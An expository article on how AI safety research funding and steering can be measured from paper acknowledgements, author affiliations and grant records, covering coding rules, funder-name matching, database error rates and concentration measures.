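# Measuring who funds and steers AI safety research from acknowledgements, affiliations and grant records

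## What counts as funding and steering AI safety research, and what traces it leaves

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its developers and users intend), tests for dangerous abilities, studies of how models compute their answers, and safeguards against misuse. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund it by employing safety researchers. Philanthropic funders give grants. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a July 2026 digest, the biggest of these funders by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Governments fund the research through research councils and newer bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

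Nobody keeps a common record of who funds AI safety research. Anyone measuring how far the field depends on one company or foundation has to use information that researchers and funders publish for other purposes: author affiliations, acknowledgements, declarations of competing interests and funders' public lists of grants.

The result also depends on how one defines the field. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, treated AI safety and AI ethics as a single community and opened their survey to anyone who described their research as relevant to it. Of the 93 people in their sample, 70.9% worked in academia. A survey confined to alignment and extreme risks might well find more company staff, even with no change in who pays whom.

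### The channels and their traces

A salary shows up on a paper as an affiliation, the institution an author lists. A company researcher's paper usually names the employer but doesn't state how much the company paid, how much computing it supplied, or whether the author or a manager chose the project. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, the disclosure rule of one of the largest machine-learning conferences, does not require authors to declare an organisation among their competing interests if they have already listed it as their primary affiliation. A professor's salary also shows up as an affiliation, but counts of funders seldom include the university that pays it.

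A project grant ought to leave two traces, a funding acknowledgement (the passage in a paper that names who paid for the work or supplied resources) and an entry in the funder's grant record. Often one of them is missing. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, went through 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite large AI models, and found no funding section or acknowledgement in 44% of them. These papers come from all of science and few can be about safety, but the blank is a problem for any count of this kind because it has several possible causes. The researchers may have had no outside money, or they may have had some and left it out. Or an employer paid for everything: internal company budgets, computing and data "leave no acknowledgment trail", as Trišović and Sivaloganathan write. (Microsoft, Open Philanthropy with its partner foundation Good Ventures,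 and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for their study, and OpenAI gave them credits.)

Grant records are also incomplete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 184 grants for 2025 on the public page of Coefficient Giving's fund for AI, but gives no total for Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had posted no grant updates since the first quarter of 2024. Longview Philanthropy moves most of its money by recommending grants to wealthy donors, so its name may be missing from both the payment and the paper.

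A fellowship pays a person for a fixed period, and the trace it leaves depends on how that person describes it. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, to work on projects in line with the company's research priorities. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. But Anthropic said when it launched the programme that fellows are not officially employees, so a fellow can list a university or nonprofit as her affiliation. A count based on affiliations would then miss Anthropic's funding.

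Regranting means passing money from one funder through another organisation to the final recipient. The recipient often thanks only the last organisation in the chain, which leaves the original funder out of the acknowledgement. Grant records may count the same money twice, because both organisations may list it. The bulletin warns that some of its figures include such repeats, for instance where Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants.

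In-kind support is help other than money, such as computing time, access to a model, or API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models over the internet. It rarely leaves a trace outside a paper's acknowledgement, which rarely states its monetary value. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) has an unusually full acknowledgement. The UK AI Security Institute gave the researchers access to a supercomputer, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave them API credits. Coefficient Giving supports their organisation, Geodesic Research. Meridian Cambridge is its fiscal sponsor, which generally means that it receives and administers money on a smaller group's behalf. Even this acknowledgement doesn't show which of the five supporters the work depended on most.

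Money that an author earns outside the project belongs in a competing-interest statement. NeurIPS asks authors to disclose financial relationships of any size from the 36 months before submission if others could think they influenced the paper. A thorough statement can add a lot to what readers learn from an affiliation. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (2026) work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and they state that several of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. A reader who saw only the affiliation would have to know Irregular's business to work that out.

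### One paper under three coding rules

Anyone who turns acknowledgements into numbers has to decide what counts. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how much latitude people and models have when they judge which of two AI answers is better or safer. All six authors list only universities (Ghent, Harvard, Oxford and São Paulo), so a count by affiliation would include no companies.

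Their acknowledgements, just before the references, list seven funders. Five are public: the Flemish Government, the Flemish research council FWO, the European Union through the European Research Council, the US National Science Foundation, and the UK's Economic and Social Research Council, which supported one author's doctoral training. The other two are companies. Apple supported one author, Lucas Monteiro Paes, through its Scholars in AI/ML fellowship, and OpenAI provided API credits for its model GPT-4o. They also thank a colleague for help in getting access to computing resources but don't say whose computers they were, so this support can't be linked to a funder from the acknowledgements alone.

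| Coding rule | What the coder counts | How the paper comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any company support | Apple fellowship and OpenAI credits | Company-supported, by two companies |
| Cash only | Apple fellowship | Company-supported, by Apple alone |
| Main funder | The public grants | Publicly funded |

The second rule is hard to apply to Apple because it paid a person, one of six authors, who may have used the fellowship for several projects. A coder who counts only cash given for the project itself would exclude both Apple and OpenAI, leaving the paper with no company support. The third rule needs funding amounts, which the paper does not give. The coder has to use a substitute, such as order of mention, which would select the Flemish Government, or number of grants, which would select FWO with four project numbers. Both are public bodies, so the choice of substitute doesn't matter here,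 but it could if an acknowledgement named a company first.

Under Trišović and Sivaloganathan's scheme, the paper would fall in a fourth class, mixed public and private funding, which makes up 12.2% of their sample. Their "private" covers foundations as well as companies, so the paper would stay in that class if a charity had given the fellowship and the credits. They separately record whether support came as money, vendor credits or hardware, which recovers some of the detail lost in the broad label.

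If every paper in a field were like this one, the company-supported share would be 100% under the first rule and zero under the third. Two studies can therefore report very different figures for corporate funding even if both have read every acknowledgement correctly.

### Who pays, who is named and who decides

Who paid for a study, whom its authors name and who decided what to study are three separate questions, though people often take an acknowledgement as the answer to all of them. The answers can differ widely, as they can for the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research launched in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute describes grants of up to £1 million from the fund. A UK government press release from February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the fund at more than £27 million and listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon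 Web Services and Anthropic among its backers, alongside public agencies and philanthropic funders. OpenAI's share was £5.6 million, about a fifth.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper that came out of this pool, names two funders, the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. This is accurate because both gave the researchers grants. A coder would classify the funding as government and philanthropic and record no company, although companies had paid into the pool.

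OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence how the fund selects projects and only lets it support more vetted proposals. This is OpenAI's own account, but it fits the sequence of events, because the institute had a pool of reviewed proposals before the money arrived. OpenAI still chose which fund to enlarge. It wrote that it wanted outside researchers to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not suit any one organisation's plans, and it picked a fund that backs such work.

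People can also influence decisions without funding the work. The press release describes the project as led by an expert advisory board, and one of the seven members it names is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Google is not on the release's list of backers, so someone tracing only the money would miss that connection.

Other programmes give the funder more say in what gets studied. OpenAI (2026) listed priority areas for its Safety Fellowship, including high-severity misuse and the oversight of AI agents, and applicants propose projects from that list. Coefficient Giving, according to the bulletin, usually finds its grantees through its own research and relies less on applications. An employer can also assign the work directly, but affiliations don't show how often AI companies do this.

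### Steering

Steering is a change in topic, method or publication that would not have happened under other funding. If the comparison were with no funding, every funder would steer most of what it paid for, because most projects would not exist without money. Steering need not be harmful. The Alignment Project supports work in cryptography and economic theory, and if it draws a cryptographer into alignment who would otherwise have studied something else, it has steered her deliberately, perhaps to everyone's benefit.

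An acknowledgement cannot establish steering, because it records only what happened, and steering depends on what would have happened without the funding. Buyl and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o both as one of the models under study and as the judge of which answer better fitted each principle, such as "reject cruelty". GPT-4o went against the consensus of the principles less than 1% of the time, which they attribute to its double role. The OpenAI credits they acknowledge steered the method, and visibly affected a result, if they would otherwise have chosen another company's model as judge, but not if they would have bought the same access with a public grant.

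Large samples are of limited help in distinguishing a funder's influence from selection, in which a funder backs people who already work on what it prefers. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download, than otherwise similar papers. When they kept only papers with complete country data, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. They present the result as an association. Part of it is close to automatic, since a researcher with OpenAI credits will naturally use OpenAI's models. Some researchers surely chose the model first and applied for credits afterwards, and this kind of selection can produce the same statistics as influence.

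Steering is hardest to see when it affects what gets published. If a funder or employer persuades someone to hold back a result, there is no paper, and so no affiliation or acknowledgement to count.

### Precision, recall and two measures of concentration

Precision and recall measure how well a method finds funders. Precision is the share of the links it reports that are real, and recall is the share of the real links that it finds. Suppose a program reads Buyl and colleagues' acknowledgements and returns the Flemish Government, FWO, the National Science Foundation, Apple, and a researcher thanked only for discussions. Four of its five answers are right, so precision is 4/5, or 0.80. It found four of the seven funders, so recall is 4/7, or about 0.57. These tests usually count a link as real if a careful human reader finds it in the same text. A program can therefore have perfect recall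 and still miss every salary and every company behind a pooled fund.

Two other measures describe how unevenly money is spread among funders. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the money, and runs from near 0, with many equal funders, to 1, with a single one. If one funder supplies 60% of the money and another 40%, the HHI is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The index is sensitive to funder matching, the linking of a funder's various names to one organisation. If the larger funder is Coefficient Giving and a coder mistakenly enters half of its money under its old name, the shares become 30%, 30% and 40%, and the HHI falls to 0.34 even though the funding is unchanged.

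The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all recipients get the same amount to nearly 1 when one gets everything. It is the average gap between recipients over all possible pairings, including each recipient with itself, divided by twice the average amount. Four groups that receive £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000 have a Gini of 0.25. If one group receives all £100,000, the Gini is 0.75. The Gini does not reflect how few parties there are. Two funders that each supply half of a field's money have a Gini of 0 but an HHI of 0.5, which most people would call a concentrated market.

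## Extracting funders from acknowledgements, and how often it goes wrong

To turn an acknowledgement into data, a person or a program finds the passage, picks out the funders' names, groups the different spellings of each name, links each group to an identifier, and classifies the organisation as a company, a public body or a philanthropy. Several teams have measured how often this goes wrong, but they studied medical papers or science as a whole, so their error rates are only a rough guide to AI safety research.

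### From a passage to a coded funder

Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016) read 7,510 cancer papers by hand for *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* and wrote down the rules they used. Finding the funders took some care, because authors name them in acknowledgements, separate funding sections, footnotes and competing-interest statements. One paper's authors thanked British and Japanese public bodies in the acknowledgements but named the company that had funded the research, OncoTherapy Science, only in the disclosure statement. A program that read only the acknowledgements would have coded that paper as publicly funded.

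Funders are hard to identify in acknowledgements because authors use "support" for money, equipment and advice alike. Grassano and colleagues counted an organisation only if the text linked its money to the paper, so they included travel money but not access to a laboratory. They treated an employer as a funder only if the paper's authors did. Eight of the 30 earlier studies they list also added funders from the authors' affiliations. Those studies would count Anthropic as the funder of a paper by its staff with no acknowledgement, while Grassano and colleagues would record no funder.

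*Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) describes the most detailed public method for the next two steps. Its program puts every name in lower case, extracts acronyms in brackets, and groups names that are at least 95% similar. It then compares each group with a list of organisations from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, and the Research Organization Registry (ROR), which gives each of more than 110,000 organisations a permanent identifier.

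The program first looked for an exact match with an organisation's official or alternative names. If that failed, it checked whether one name contained the other and the shorter was at least half the length of the longer, and then it compared acronyms. Dalsgaard and colleagues checked by hand only the unmatched names that occurred more than 1,000 times. For those that occurred 100 to 1,000 times, a language model built to spot names looked for an organisation within the string, and the program ran the rules again. A final search accepted anything at least 90% similar to a listed name.

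When several organisations match a funder's name, the program picks one in the same country as the paper's first author. If that doesn't settle it, the program tries the countries of the last, second and third authors in turn, and then picks the organisation that occurs most often in OpenAlex. This last step favours large funders over small ones with similar names.

Studies often classify funders by words in their names. In *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa*, El-Ouahi (2023) took "Minist" to indicate a government body, "Foundation" a nonprofit (unless it was related to the government), and "Inc", "Corp" or "LLC" a company, and used web searches for the rest. Most AI safety funders would need a web search, since names like "OpenAI", "Anthropic" and "Coefficient Giving" contain none of these terms. The rules would also class an AI company's charitable foundation as a nonprofit.

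### One funder under several names

The table applies Dalsgaard and colleagues' name-matching rules to wordings that authors might use, assuming the reference list identifies the funder only by its official name, "Open Philanthropy".

| Wording in the acknowledgement | Result |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Exact match |
| Open Philanthropy Project | Match: the official name covers 17 of 25 characters |
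| Open Phil | Match, just: 9 of 17 characters |
| Coefficient Giving | No match |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | No match: 17 of 47 characters |
| Good Ventures | No match |

Adding "Coefficient Giving" to the list as an alternative name fixes the fourth row but not the fifth, where the new name makes up only 18 of the 47 characters. Matching therefore works when an acknowledgement gives either name alone, but fails when it gives both. The name-spotting model might catch the combined wording, but only if that wording occurred at least 100 times.

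Whether to count Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, its partner organisation, as one funder or two depends more on the coder's decision than on a better program. Grassano and colleagues usually merged funders up to the highest organisational level, so that a government agency counted as its ministry. Doing the same here would give one funder. Either choice is defensible if the coder states it.

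Some names are too vague to match to a single funder on any list. El-Ouahi had to drop "University of Technology" and "Ministry of Science and Education" because several countries have institutions with those names. "The Foundation" or "an AI safety fund" would also be too vague to keep.

### What hand checks found

Grassano and colleagues coded papers from 2011 that had at least one author in the UK, and found that 52.1% named a funder. They compared their coding with two databases. Of the papers in which they had found a funder, Web of Science, Clarivate's subscription index, had funding data for 92.8%, while MEDLINE/PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index, had it for 41.9%. Precision was above 94% in both.

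The 92.8% counts a paper as a success if the database lists any funder at all, even the wrong one, so it doesn't show that the lists are accurate. Among the papers for which both Grassano and colleagues and Web of Science found funding, Web of Science listed the wrong number of funders in 32% (too few in 10.5% and too many in 21.5%). MEDLINE/PubMed's lists were wrong in 75.2% of the papers where it had rightly found funding. It covered 17 funders, mostly large American ones, while the readers had found 2,549.

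Some of the surplus funders came from competing-interest statements. One paper reported no funding for the study, then listed organisations that had paid for other work by its authors' department or data provider, including GlaxoSmithKline and Novo Nordisk. Web of Science recorded the whole list as funders of the study. In AI safety research, the same mistake would list an AI company as a paper's funder because an author had once consulted for it.

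Álvarez-Bornstein, Morillo and Bordons (2017), funded by the Spanish economy ministry, tested a narrower step in *Funding acknowledgments in the Web of Science*. They took 1,045 articles from 2014 by researchers in Spain. Web of Science had already captured each article's funding passage, and they checked whether the funders and grant numbers had reached the separate fields that analysts usually count. Some information was missing in 12.2% of the articles, more often when the passage was long. Some of these articles were missing only grant numbers, and at most 9.8% of the full sample were missing a funder's name.

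They also found other errors that seem likely to occur with AI safety acknowledgements. In 20.1% of articles, at least one entry named a programme or project instead of the funder. The same error would occur if an author thanked "the Alignment Project" without mentioning the UK AI Security Institute. Web of Science also split some funders' names at a comma, turning Spain's "Ministry of Agricultural, Land and Marine Resources" into two funders. The name of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could be split in the same way.

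The 12.2% excludes papers whose funding passage Web of Science missed altogether. Álvarez-Bornstein and colleagues cite a study of Dutch climate research by Koier and Horlings, which found this failure in 24% of papers.

Dalsgaard and colleagues tested the whole process, from the published paper to the matched organisation. They read the full acknowledgements of 250 random articles from Web of Science and compared them with the matched data. For OpenAlex and for Dimensions, a commercial database from Digital Science, they used subsets of 100 articles. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden and the US National Science Foundation funded their work.

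| Source of funder data | Recall | Precision | Papers with every funder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, matched by Dalsgaard and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.96 | 54% |
| OpenAlex, September 2025 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 42% |
| Dimensions, January 2025 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 48% |

The recall figures pool all the funders in the sample. Recall in Web of Science rises to 0.78 when averaged paper by paper, presumably because the database misses a larger share of the funders on papers that list many. The two subsets included only papers with at least one associated funder. If that means a funder recorded in the database, the subsets excluded papers for which OpenAlex or Dimensions had no funders, and the true recall is lower.

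All three sources had at least one correct funder for 95% or more of the papers, so they are quite good at showing that a paper had outside funding. They are poor at giving the full list of funders, which matters a lot for studying AI safety funding because a company's fellowship or credits are often listed after several public grants.

The databases also disagree. Dalsgaard and colleagues compared 2 million papers that appear in both Web of Science and OpenAlex, and 4 million in both Web of Science and Dimensions, keeping only papers with complete funding records. The paired databases shared at least one funder for 88% to 89% of papers. But OpenAlex had all of Web of Science's funders for only 66% of papers, and Dimensions had them all for 64%. Web of Science had all of OpenAlex's funders for 80% of papers and all of Dimensions' for 67%. No database lists all the funders found in the others,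 so combining them would raise recall but somewhat lower precision.

Dalsgaard and colleagues also tried using large language models to judge whether a match was correct. In these early experiments, the models tended to confuse different organisations or give wrong answers confidently.

### Why small funders disappear

Dalsgaard and colleagues began with 7.4 million distinct funder names, counting every spelling separately, and found at least one match for 1.9 million. The unmatched names are mostly rare, so the matches still cover 72% of all mentions.

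| How often the name occurs | Distinct names | Share unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times or more | 2,901 | 0.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 24,001 | 20.5% |
| 10 to 100 | 263,449 | 57.9% |
| 1 to 10 | 7,108,735 | 73.5% |

Many of the rare names in the last row are odd wordings for an organisation that also has a common name, so the row doesn't mean that three-quarters of small funders are missed. El-Ouahi lists 14 wordings for one Moroccan university, including one that begins "Welcome Grant From The". Missing such variants matters little for a large funder, because the program still recognises its usual name, but a small funder may have only rare names. If a dozen papers thank a new AI safety fund in five different wordings, each wording falls in or near the last row, far below the threshold for a check by hand.

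Only about 4% of successful matches were exact matches with a funder's official or alternative name. More than half came from names that began or ended with another name, and about a quarter came from acronyms. The 0.96 precision in the sample of 250 papers shows that these looser rules work for well-known funders. But most funder mentions in a random sample of papers are of common funders, so that figure is little help in estimating how often the program mistakes an obscure funder for another.

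When extraction misses small funders, a field looks more concentrated than it is. For example, if 60 of 100 acknowledgements go to one large funder and two each go to 20 small ones, the HHI by share of acknowledgements is 0.37. If a program finds every mention of the large funder but finds only five of the small funders, the HHI doubles to 0.74. An analyst could avoid this by keeping each unmatched name as a separate funder, but then a fund with five spellings is counted as five funders.

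The loss may also bias comparisons between types of funder. Dalsgaard and colleagues found that government funding was concentrated in fewer institutions than corporate or philanthropic funding. A larger share of corporate and philanthropic mentions therefore probably involves rare names, so a count of matched funders would overstate the government share.

A funder's name can also go unmatched because the registry has no entry for it. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for publications, is moving its older list of funders into ROR. ROR aims to cover the entries that people widely use, and about a third of the old list accounts for most of the use. A small fund could therefore have no entry, and its name would match nothing even if every paper spelled it correctly.

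Worse, matching software could link a name to the wrong organisation. OpenAlex found this error in its affiliation data, where companies and small institutes with short names and no ROR record are most at risk. In 2026 it reported that its software had linked a Japanese engineering firm's "System Equipments" division to a Chinese organisation on a US trade blacklist. Several AI safety groups are named after ordinary words, such as the security company Irregular, and could be mismatched in the same way.

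### Where the databases get their data

Web of Science began collecting funding acknowledgements in August 2008. Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas (2016), in *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data*, examined its records for 2009 to 2015. Journal articles and reviews were 73% of the publications but more than 99% of those with a funding acknowledgement. Only 618 of the 1.5 million meeting abstracts had one. Coverage was patchy for publications not in English and, until 2015, almost absent in the social sciences. By 2022, according to El-Ouahi, Web of Science also had a field for grant details from outside repositories.

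Scopus, Elsevier's competing index, added funder data in 2013. When Álvarez-Bornstein and colleagues wrote, Scopus recorded only funders that were named in the acknowledgements and included in Crossref's standard list, a rule that excludes new and obscure funders.

Crossref relies on publishers to supply funder names when they register a paper's DOI, and they often don't. Funders can also register their grants with Crossref. Its *Piecing together the Research Nexus* describes matching procedures that look for links nobody has supplied, and its *Matching funders in scholarly metadata* covers a newer effort to connect funder names to ROR identifiers.

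Dimensions combines funders' own databases, acknowledgements it extracts from full texts, and links it infers between grants and papers. Digital Science doesn't fully disclose its matching methods. Dalsgaard and colleagues counted fewer than 700 distinct funders in Dimensions, and they warn that this coverage favours large, established ones. For comparison, Grassano and colleagues found 2,549 funders in one year of UK cancer research.

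OpenAlex took its funding data from Crossref until 2025, so it shared Crossref's gaps. In *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024) studied papers in African journals using a November 2023 copy of OpenAlex and found that funder information was among its weaker fields. Records were less complete and less accurate for papers that neither Scopus nor Web of Science covered, which limits OpenAlex's usefulness for filling gaps in those two databases.

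### OpenAlex since 2026

OpenAlex has since changed how it collects funding data, with a three-year, $3.6 million grant from Wellcome, the British health research foundation. It now extracts funder names from the full text of papers and takes grant data directly from funders. OpenAlex (2026) reported that full texts had yielded 27 million funder links by early 2026.

OpenAlex also made each award a separate record, with its own identifier and links to the funder and the resulting papers. Before that, it held grant details only as fragments attached to a paper. Award records can supply details that acknowledgements lack. For example, a dataset on mammals listed only the US National Science Foundation and a grant number, and OpenAlex used the number to add the lead researcher, the dates and the amount, $1,130,504. An analyst could in principle use the amounts to identify a paper's main funder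 instead of guessing from the order of names.

In *After Researchfish*, Harrison and Demes put the total at more than 16 million awards from roughly 30,000 funders, over half of them linked to at least one output. Harrison works for Europe PMC, which supplies many of the links, and Demes leads the OpenAlex project. Despite that total, only about 15% of journal articles from 2025 have both a funder and a specific grant number, up from 6% for 2015.

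Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, tested the new data independently of OpenAlex. They used 5,004 publications funded by the Dutch Research Council (NWO), so a complete database would list a funder for every publication whose authors had named one. De Jonge works for part of NWO. In February 2026, OpenAlex had funding information for 78.0% of the publications, compared with 78.1% for Scopus, 81.1% for Dimensions and 83.1% for Web of Science. In the pair's earlier study of the same papers, in 2022, Crossref had it for 67%.

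This test measures whether a record lists any funder, even the wrong one. In the Crossref data, 67% of the papers had some funding information, but only 53% named NWO and 45% had its correct identifier. OpenAlex's 78% may likewise include papers that don't name NWO. OpenAlex was also missing funding data for 224 papers that had it in Crossref. For most of these, Crossref had a funder's name but no identifier, as is usual for small funders.

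Kramer (2026), in *Open funding metadata*, looked up the same papers in OpenAIRE, an open European database that links papers to funded projects, and found funding information for 61.0% of them. She also lists the funders whose records OpenAlex was collecting directly in early 2026, which are mostly national research agencies. The list includes Wellcome and the Gates Foundation but not Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures or the Long-Term Future Fund.

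The Tula Foundation, a private Canadian foundation that runs the Hakai Institute for coastal science, is a closer parallel to a small AI safety funder. In a case study published by OpenAlex, Demes, who once worked for the institute, tried to find everything the foundation had supported. Looking up the funder's name was not enough, so he also searched affiliations, full texts and the name of a field station. This produced 1,684 candidates. A language model screened them, Demes checked every exclusion by hand, and 170 turned out to be false matches. Some of these errors came from a protein that is also called Hakai, and others from the Russian city of Tula.

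He estimated recall at 90% by comparing his results with the institute's own publication list. He gives precision as 95%, but 1,514 genuine works out of 1,684 candidates is 90%. This is a respectable result for an obscure funder, though it required six kinds of search and someone who knew the subject. A full-text search for Anthropic would also return unrelated papers, since cosmologists have written about the anthropic principle for decades.

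### Safety research outside the journals

These databases were built around journal articles with DOIs, but AI safety researchers publish much of their work in other forms. Preprints are the easiest of these to handle because they usually have an acknowledgement and an identifier, but the databases may not have processed their text. In Kramer and de Jonge's sample, OpenAlex had extracted the text of 78% of the papers that were free on publishers' websites, but only 7% of those that were free only through a repository. If the share was similarly low for preprint servers, OpenAlex still depended on the data supplied with the DOI for most preprints. OpenAlex reports that its coverage of preprints is rising.

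Funding data is less complete for workshop papers. Many have no DOI, so no publisher has sent Crossref anything about them, and Paul-Hus and colleagues found that Web of Science recorded little funding data for anything but articles and reviews. Conference papers have also been hard to identify. When OpenAlex replaced its system for classifying publications in 2026, the number of conference papers rose from 2.8 million to 18.2 million, largely because the old system had labelled many of them as articles. An earlier study that used the conference-paper label to find AI conference papers would have missed most of them.

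AI companies publish some safety results only on their own websites. Such a page often has no DOI or funding statement, though the company presumably paid for the work. A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, may thank a grant-maker in a footnote, but no publisher passes the footnote on to a database. Datasets have no acknowledgements section to extract, which matters in a field that produces many test sets. Only 1% of datasets published since 2015 have both a funder and a grant number in OpenAlex.

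The missing work probably has different funders from the rest. Companies fund the work on their own web pages, and forum posts often come from independent researchers on small philanthropic grants. A count based on journal databases would then overstate the role of universities and public agencies. Anyone studying AI safety does better to assemble a list of papers and posts from the field's own venues and read the acknowledgements directly. Grassano and colleagues did this by hand for 7,510 papers, so a small team can do it on a fairly large scale.

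### What authors leave out

Better extraction can't recover a funder that the authors never named. Grassano and colleagues tried to measure such omissions by emailing researchers whose papers listed no funder. Among those who replied, 18% of the 49 whose papers had no acknowledgements section reported outside funding, as did 14% of the 28 whose papers had acknowledgements but named no funder. Grassano and colleagues estimated from these replies that fewer than 3% of all papers in their sample had outside funding and mentioned none of it.

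That is reassuring, but fewer than four in ten authors replied, and those who had concealed a funder may have been less willing to. The survey also didn't cover papers that named one funder and omitted another. At least half of those who replied said their employer had paid, which they had evidently not thought worth stating.

Studies that begin with a funder's own list of papers find more omissions. Grassano and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Butler, which found that researchers with grants from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council acknowledged the council in 75% of their papers. Paul-Hus and colleagues cite Rigby's warning that some authors also acknowledge support they never received, or credit a grant with more papers than it paid for.

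Authors' omissions and database errors compound. If authors name 75% of their funders and a database finds 73% of those, as in Dalsgaard and colleagues' test of Web of Science, the database captures about 55% of the real funding links, assuming the errors are unrelated. Reading a sample of papers by hand would show which named funders the database missed, but identifying funders that authors left out requires an outside source, such as a funder's list of grants. Those lists are also incomplete. Paul-Hus and colleagues cite a study of the Austrian Science Fund in which more than half of the papers it had supported were found only through acknowledgements.

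## Company presence at AI conferences, by affiliation and by acknowledgement

Many studies count affiliations instead of acknowledgements, because acknowledgements leave so much out and nearly every conference paper lists affiliations. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) used a language model to read the first 2,000 characters of 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and obtained affiliations for 73,501 of them (99.3%). By contrast, Trišović and Sivaloganathan found no funding section or acknowledgement in 44% of the papers they examined.

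Many papers list several institutions, so an analyst needs a rule for deciding when a paper counts as a company's.

### Four counting rules

Suppose a paper has five authors. The first two list a university, the next two list Anthropic, and the fifth lists both a university and Google DeepMind.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any author | At least one author lists a company | Company paper |
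| Majority of authors | Three of five list a company | Company paper |
| Lead author | The first author lists only a university | University paper |
| Fractional counting | (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 | 0.5 company, 0.5 university |

Fractional counting divides credit for a paper among institutions in proportion to their authors. Here it splits the fifth author's share in two, so Anthropic gets 0.4 of the paper, Google DeepMind 0.1 and the universities 0.5. The shares add up to one, so the rule suits measures of concentration such as the HHI. Under the any-author rule, the same paper would count once for Anthropic and once for Google DeepMind.

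The lead-author rule is meant to credit whoever did most of the work, since that person usually comes first on a machine-learning paper. The any-author rule is better for studying access to company resources. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) uses it because one company author probably gives the whole team that access.

They also tried the majority rule on the same papers, a random 100 from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing. Under the any-author rule 44 were industry papers, and under the majority rule 23 were. The university total rose from 50 to 72. (Canada's science and engineering research council and its privacy commissioner funded the study.)

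The choice of rule may also affect their main finding. They found that industry's share of the most important works the 100 papers cited, such as datasets and pre-trained models, was more than three times the expected share. The expected share was 13.3%, an earlier study's figure for industry's share of the whole ACL Anthology in 2022. But 44% of their own sample came from industry under the rule they used for citations. The Anthology covers many more venues than one conference, so both figures could be right. If the figures differ partly because the studies counted differently, though, the excess is smaller than it looks.

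### The asterisks in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on the risks of advanced AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides part of its secretariat. Its reference list applies a majority rule: an asterisk marks any work that a for-profit AI company published, or most of whose authors work for one. The invented paper would get an asterisk because three of its five authors work for a company. A paper with two company authors out of four would not, and neither would a university paper that OpenAI funded.

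Some papers that should have an asterisk under the rule don't. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design used in most current language models, has none, though six of its eight authors listed Google. The AlphaFold 3 paper, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* also lack one. All three appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, while many preprints from the same companies have asterisks, so perhaps whoever added them checked formal publications less closely.

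There is at least one error in the other direction. OpenScholar, a system for searching scientific literature, has an asterisk, although its authors came mainly from universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The marks still help readers tell whether a company is describing its own model, but anyone using them to work out industry's share of the evidence should recheck the affiliations.

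### How affiliations go wrong

Databases often lack affiliations that are printed on the paper. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of that database, cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of records lacked some or all of their institutions. Conference papers may be especially prone to this. *The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies* (2021) compared four databases and examined why Dimensions showed fewer papers from Qatar University than Microsoft Academic did. Dimensions contained almost all the missing papers but did not list the university on them. Most were conference papers or book chapters for which Dimensions had no affiliations.

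A more recent test found smaller losses, though it covered journals, where records tend to be better. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, used data from October 2026 on 200 German institutions and 639 leading journals. They kept only journals with similar numbers of papers in OpenAlex and Scopus, so that any difference would come mainly from the affiliations. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus, but the two ranked the institutions in nearly the same order. OpenAlex therefore seems good enough for comparing institutions, but less suitable for counting one institution's papers.

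Lovakov and Sterligov also confirmed that OpenAlex had fixed a fault in its search by institution, which used to miss a paper if the institution's authors all came after the first 100 names. This matters for AI companies because some of their reports on new models have several hundred authors.

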